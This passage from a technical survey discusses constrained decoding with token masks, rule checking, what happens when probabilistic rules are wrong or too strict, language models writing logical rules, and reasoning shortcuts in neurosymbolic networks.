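*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) finds that masking does much less damage. It tested ten models on mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles and writing, comparing free answers with answers in four formats, including JSON, produced with and without masking. On the six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect,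 and in 36 of these the effect was already present without masking.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Masking lowered scores by 1.2 points on Qwen3 8B, about 4 points on gpt-oss 20B, and 25.3 points on Llama 3.1 8B. The gpt-oss 20B measurement was noisy.

A likely reason for the disagreement is that some formats leave less room for reasoning than others. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, the record has a single field for the final answer. The mask forces the model to answer immediately, whereas an unmasked model can ignore the format and work through the problem first. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that this restriction matters most for small models, which may need to write down intermediate steps.

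In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) kept the prompt and format the same and changed only the mask. They also proved that, for a fixed piece of reasoning, masking never lowers the probability of a correct answer that obeys the rules. Masking divides that answer's probability at each step by the feasible mass, the total probability of the allowed tokens, which is never more than 1.

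This theorem is compatible with the distortion in the two-token example. Suppose the correct answer is among the valid texts that begin with *b*. Without a mask, these texts have a total probability of 9%. Masking raises this to 10%, whereas conditioning raises it to 91%. But masking also raises the probability of the valid texts that begin with *a* from 0.9% to 90%. The masked model's errors are therefore usually valid texts, while most of the unmasked model's errors are invalid texts that a program can detect.

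In their experiments, masks helped most when the rule contained information about the answer. One task was to join the last letters of four names, and the mask required exactly four letters. When they applied the mask only to the final answer and kept the earlier reasoning the same, accuracy rose by 3 to 6 points across six models. Dictating how the reasoning should begin gave mixed results and lowered one model's score on a competition mathematics test by 6.6 points.

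If a model already follows the format, the mask changes little. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models, and all produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time without enforcement. On three of the models, enforcing the format changed the accuracy of the values by −0.7 to +3.3 points. Those tests used only 115 examples, and 4% to 19% of the outputs were still invalid with enforcement on, so a provider's enforcement setting doesn't always guarantee valid output.

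In tests by Lee and colleagues, two recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, did slightly better with JSON masking than with free answers. GPT-5.4 nano also handled masked JSON well, but it lost 59 points on mathematics when the mask enforced XML instead, compared with only 2.7 points when the prompt asked for XML without a mask.

For a fixed format, plain masking is therefore a sensible default if the model can reason before the mask is applied and someone has compared its accuracy with and without the mask. The corrections are more useful when the rule excludes answers to which the model assigns high probability, as with the renamed functions, or when the probabilities of the valid texts matter.

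### Which rules a mask can enforce

A mask needs a checker that can decide whether an unfinished text can be completed into a valid one. How hard this is depends on the rule.

**Regular patterns** need only a finite automaton. Dates, phone numbers, a choice from a list, and JSON records with fixed fields are all regular. The enrolment rules are regular too, because there are only nine legal combinations and the automaton can have a path for each.

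**Grammars** also describe nesting, such as brackets inside brackets to any depth. Checking text against a grammar requires a stack, which records the brackets that are still open. Grammars can describe most of the syntax of SQL and programming languages.

Grammars that allow the same sequences produce the same mask, but checking text against them can take different amounts of computation. Alpay and Senturk compare two grammars that both allow every sequence of the letters *a* and *b*. With one, the checker does a constant amount of work per letter. The other allows many ways to split a sequence, and a checker that keeps them all stores about 167 million splits for a sequence of 1,000 letters. Konathala and colleagues had the same kind of problem with their encodings of the Warcraft maps.

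Some rules go beyond grammar and depend on the surrounding program, such as that a function must exist in the installed version of a library or that a value must have the right type. A checker can enforce these rules if it has a list of the functions or a type system, but this can be slow. Li and colleagues found that checking every token against the type rules took too long, so their program checked tokens from most to least probable and stopped once it had covered enough of the total probability. It still restarted the text whenever the checker spent more than 60 seconds on a single token. If a rule is an arbitrary logical formula, deciding whether a text can still satisfy it is a satisfiability problem, which can also take very long.

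A mask can't enforce meaning, except for the parts that someone can turn into one of these rules. A type checker accepts a program that calculates the wrong thing, and *matrix_power* is a valid function name in PyTorch 2.0 even where it's the wrong function to call. A mask can require an enrolment record to say that the student took Logic before KR, but it can't check whether the student really took Logic. Some properties, such as whether a program passes its tests, can be checked only once the text is complete, so the system has to generate the whole text and then accept or reject it.

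## When the rules are wrong, incomplete or satisfied for bad reasons

Most of the methods so far assume that the rules are known and correct. But rules can be missing or forbid things that do happen, and a network can satisfy correct rules while misinterpreting its inputs.

### No evidence can raise a probability of zero

Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence on the probability of a state:

*P*(state | evidence) = *P*(evidence | state) × *P*(state) ÷ *P*(evidence)

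If *P*(state) is zero, the state's posterior probability is zero too, however strongly the evidence points to it. For example, if a model gives zero probability to a student taking AI without Probability, that probability stays zero even after the department receives three independent reports of it, each 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

| Starting probability | After one report | After two | After three |
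|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose a transfer student really does take Logic and AI without Probability. The PSDD gives this record zero probability, which makes the probability of the whole dataset zero. It therefore scores worse than the independent model, even though it described the other hundred students better.

Fitting the PSDD by counting would not reveal the problem. It would count the transfer student as one more person who takes Logic without Probability, so 12 in 30 would become 12 in 31. The zero appears only when a program computes the probability of the student's record. The probability that this student takes KR would then be 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

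### Leaving room for exceptions

One remedy is a noise term, which mixes a little unrestricted probability into the model. With a 1% share spread evenly over the sixteen states, the formula is

*P*′(state) = 0.99 × *P*(state) + 0.01 × 1/16

The transfer student's record then has a probability of about 0.06%. Each of the other hundred records loses at most 1% of its probability, so their joint probability falls to about 37% of its old value at worst. This loss is acceptable because the dataset would otherwise have probability zero.

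But the impossible states now have a total probability of 0.44%, and deductions are no longer certain. The rules require a student who takes KR without Logic to take AI, but the mixture gives a 98.8% probability that such a student does. A program can still flag suspicious records by computing the chance that each one came from the noise term. That chance is 100% for the transfer student and about 10% for a student who takes Logic, Probability and AI without KR, a legal but rare combination.

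Another remedy is to model the true enrolment separately from the recorded one. The rules apply only to the true enrolment, and each course has, say, a 1% chance of being recorded wrongly. Given the transfer student's record, the PSDD would give a 73% probability that the student takes only Logic and the AI entry is a mistake, and a 12% probability that both entries are correct but a clerk left out Probability. Forbidden enrolments still have exactly zero probability of being true, which is appropriate when the record contains a typing error. But the transfer student's record is correct, and the model attributes it to an error because it allows no exceptions to the rule.

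Soft weights can loosen one rule and leave the others strict, but states that break the loosened rule then keep some probability. Choosing a remedy requires knowing why records break the rules. Recording errors should break each rule occasionally, so if nearly all violations are of one rule, that rule is probably wrong.

### How a wrong rule changes the answers

People mostly use hidden Markov models to infer a hidden sequence from noisy observations, such as someone's activities from motion sensor data. Patel and Damiano (2026), in *Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models*, build rules into these models by giving each rule a controller, which does the same job as a finite automaton in text generation. The model then gives zero probability to every sequence that breaks a rule.

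They also prove an exact formula for the damage that wrong rules do. The share of probability in the wrong place is

1 − *μ*(both) ÷ max(*μ*(supplied), *μ*(true))

where *μ* is the probability that a set of rules holds in the model without rules, given the observations, and "both" means that the supplied and the true rules hold together. The formula follows from conditioning alone, so it also applies to the independent enrolment model.

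| Mistake in the AI rule | Supplied rules hold | Both sets hold | Probability in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 81.0% | 77.3% | 4.5% |
| Reversed ("Probability requires AI") | 60.3% | 56.7% | 26.7% |

The reversed rule also gives zero probability to three combinations that 15 of the 100 students chose. The formula assumes that the rest of the model stays the same, so it does not cover a model refitted under the wrong rules.

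Patel and Damiano tested faulty rules on 150 simulated test sequences. The "wrong order" rules swap two activities, A and B, and the contradictory rules require each of two activities to come before the other.

| Rules supplied | Positions correct | Sequences that obey the supplied rules | Sequences that obey the true rules | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.1% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
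| Order left out | 98.0% | 100% | 99.3% | 0 |
| Wrong order | 92.8% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Contradictory | – | – | 0 | 100% |

The contradictory rules produce the most useful failure, because the program returns nothing and somebody has to find out why. With the wrong order, every answer is invalid but still passes the program's own check. Nearly 93% of the positions are still right, so a user who looks only at accuracy could also miss the error.

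Leaving out the order did almost no harm, but the test made omissions look less harmful than they can be. Without any rules, the model already got 97.9% of positions right and 87.3% of its sequences were valid, so the observations contained most of what the rules could have added.

### Where the rules come from

Rules usually come from experts, but they can contradict each other, as the University of Washington volunteers' rules did. They can also exclude real cases, as the San Francisco route model excluded some taxi trips.

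A program can also take the rules from a list of observed cases. Under the closed-world assumption, every case missing from the list is impossible. Kisa and colleagues made this assumption in 2014 with a list that included the test cases. Antonucci and colleagues use a partial version. Their algorithm splits the variables into two halves and groups records whose first halves are similar. Within each group, it allows every observed first half to occur with every observed second half.

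On the enrolments, this can allow combinations that the rules forbid or exclude ones that they permit. Suppose the first half is Logic and KR, and the algorithm groups students by whether they took Logic. Among those who did, it correctly allows Logic, Probability and AI without KR, which nobody chose. Among the others, some took KR and some took only Probability, so it also allows just KR and Probability, which the rules forbid. If the algorithm made a separate group for each choice about Logic and KR, it would exclude the forbidden combination but also the legal one that nobody chose.

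Antonucci and colleagues counted the real test records to which their circuits gave zero probability. On a dataset with 16 variables, the count was 4 to 23 out of 3,236, depending on the settings. On another with 69 variables, it was 582 to 793 out of 3,482, or 17% to 23%. They removed these records before computing the scores, and acknowledge that this gave their method an unfair advantage. The method is reasonable when the data cover nearly everything that can happen, which is much harder with 69 variables than with 16.

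### Rules written by language models

Language models are the newest source of rules. Bortolotti and colleagues gave open models a written description of a task and a list of its variables, and had them write the rules as logic. They then compared the states that the models' rules allow with those that the correct rules allow. Precision is the share of states allowed by the models' rules that are possible, recall is the share of possible states that the models' rules allow, and F1 combines the two into one score.

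On the 18 neurosymbolic tasks, the best model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 0.80 precision, 0.84 recall and 0.79 F1, and 8% of its attempts contained syntax errors. The weakest model had an F1 of 0.04. Across models, recall was usually higher than precision, so the rules they wrote tended to be too loose. Results also depended heavily on the type of problem. gpt-oss-120b reached an F1 of 0.96 on logic puzzles but only 0.32 on a collection of harder combinatorial problems.

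These averages include poor prompts and awkward output formats. With a detailed description, step-by-step reasoning and rules written as Python code, three of the models did as follows on the 18 tasks:

| Model | Rules exactly right | Rules wrong | No usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| olmo3-32b-think | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| qwen3-8b | 10 | 1 | 7 |

Bortolotti and colleagues then built the written rules into semantic probabilistic layers and trained the networks. For the Warcraft maps, two of the language models wrote rules that allowed 1.75 times as many states as the correct rules, and F1 fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Training can teach a network to avoid states that loose rules wrongly allow, but it can't restore a legal state that overly strict rules exclude. One set of rules by qwen3-8b allowed only 2% of the legal states, and F1 fell by 0.11.

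Some networks also lost 0.05 to 0.09 when the written rules were exactly right, so part of that 0.11 is probably variation between training runs. The test used only open models with at most 117 billion parameters, and stronger models may well do better. It also gave the models the complete list of variables. A department that has forgotten about transfer students would leave out the variable for them, and a model couldn't then write an exception for those students.

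### Right answers from wrong concepts

A network can misinterpret its input and still follow correct rules to the right answer, using concepts that don't mean what their names suggest. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut.

One example is DeepProbLog's addition task, in which only the sums are labelled. If the training set contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. The sums would then be 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, which are both correct even though every digit is misread.

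Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six pairs add up to 5, so 60 readings fit the two examples and only one is right. The table shows how many remain when the training data contain more information.

| Training data | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Two sums | 60 |
| Two sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Two sums and two products | 4 |
| Two sums, plus 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

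Adding the products does not leave only the correct reading, as Marconato and colleagues say it does, because a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 also gets both sums and both products right. The extra sums work better because 5 + 5 = 10 holds only if the network reads 5 correctly, and the other digits follow from that.

More data does not always help, as in the test where swapping every 0 and 1 left all the labels unchanged. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) proves that, in general, labels alone are not enough to identify the correct concepts.

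Changing how the system enforces the rules does not prevent shortcuts either. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) explains that they affect fuzzy logic, the semantic loss and exact layers such as DeepProbLog's, because training rewards correct labels and obedience to the rules without checking whether the concepts are correct.

A shortcut leaves the guarantee of zero probability intact, because the guarantee covers only the network's symbols. A circuit can ensure that "red light" and "go" never occur together, but it doesn't ensure that the symbol "red light" refers to actual red lights. In another example from the overview, a car must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights stops every time it should. But if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will then drive on even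 when there are pedestrians on the road.

### How often shortcuts occur

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained networks on every possible combination of digits and examined 30 near-perfect networks for each method. Shortcuts affected 97% of the DeepProbLog networks, 83% of those with the semantic loss and all of those with fuzzy logic. These networks saw both digits at once, and no network learned a shortcut when it read each digit separately.

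Reading each digit separately is not enough if the training data leave out too much. In a harder version of the task, the networks were trained on only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can then read even digits as odd and odd digits as even, and still get the sums right. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The three remedies were labels for some of the digits, a penalty that spreads predictions over all ten digits, and a second network that has to reconstruct the images.

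| Method | Sums | Digits | Sums, all three remedies | Digits, all three remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 |
| Fuzzy logic | 98.1 | 0.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

The networks got nearly every sum right while misidentifying nearly every digit. No remedy worked reliably on its own. In a separate test, learning two tasks together worked well. DeepProbLog scored 0 on digits after training only on sums, 38 after training only on products, and 99.8 after training on both.

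On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the car's actions and only 39.4 on the concepts. Training on labels for the concepts raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. People who judged the system only by its actions would therefore rate the version with the worse concept score slightly higher.

### Preventing and detecting shortcuts

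Labelling every concept in every image works but takes a lot of effort. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes using prototypes, where people label a few examples of each concept and the network assigns a new image to the concept whose examples are most similar. This method needs far fewer labels, but the concepts have to form distinct groups. According to Marconato and colleagues' overview, neither prototypes nor full concept labels removed every shortcut from the driving task.

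*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives an extreme example of a shortcut that later training doesn't repair. A network can read every pair of digits that adds up to 10 as an 8 and a 2. Its loss is then already as low as possible, so more training doesn't push it towards reading the digits correctly. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) adds soft prior knowledge about the concepts. In most runs this resolved the targeted shortcut, but the network's own readings improved less than those of the complete system.

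Other methods look for shortcuts before training. One method is to count the readings that fit a task, as in the table of 60, 15, 4 and 1. An approximate model counter can do this for larger tasks. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and adds rules until no shortcuts are left. In the driving example, a rule that red and green lights are never on together would help to separate red lights from pedestrians, since pedestrians do appear at green lights. For the addition task, there is no sensible rule to add.

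If some shortcuts remain, the system can at least report its uncertainty. A method called bears trains five to ten networks and pushes them to interpret the concepts in different ways that all fit the labels. The networks agree on concepts that the data determine and disagree on the others, so people can label only the concepts on which the networks disagree.

### Are explicit mistakes easier to correct?

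Bortolotti and colleagues respond to worries about wrong rules by arguing that people can read, inspect and correct written rules. In the transfer student's case, a program that checks the record against each rule immediately finds that it breaks only "if AI, then Probability". The department can add a variable for transfer credit, change the rule to "if AI, then Probability or transfer credit", recompile the circuit and count again. The new rule covers every transfer student, and the other rules stay the same. A neural network that has learned a wrong pattern has no single line to edit, and retraining it on a few corrected examples may change other answers too.

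But someone has to notice the mistake first, and exact enforcement can hide it. A token mask with a wrong rule prevents the model from writing the records that would reveal the mistake, and a filter throws them away. In Patel and Damiano's test, the program with the wrong order found no violations. It is therefore safer to run new rules as a check for a while, and keep the records that fail, before using the rules to set probabilities to zero. Rules that are too loose are harder to catch this way because they let impossible records pass. For loose rules, a solver can produce examples of allowed states, and an expert can say whether such a student could exist.

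Anyone in the department can read three enrolment rules, but nobody is likely to read the 10,806 rules that Konathala and colleagues compiled for a Warcraft map. People would instead have to review the shorter description the rules were generated from, and either trust or test the translation into rules.

Checking the rules doesn't reveal shortcuts, because the rules are correct and the mistake is in the concepts the network learned. Reading the network's explanations may even mislead people, since the car that stops for a pedestrian reports a red light. Finding the mistake takes labelled examples of the concepts. A few dozen labelled digits would expose the network that reads 4 as 3.
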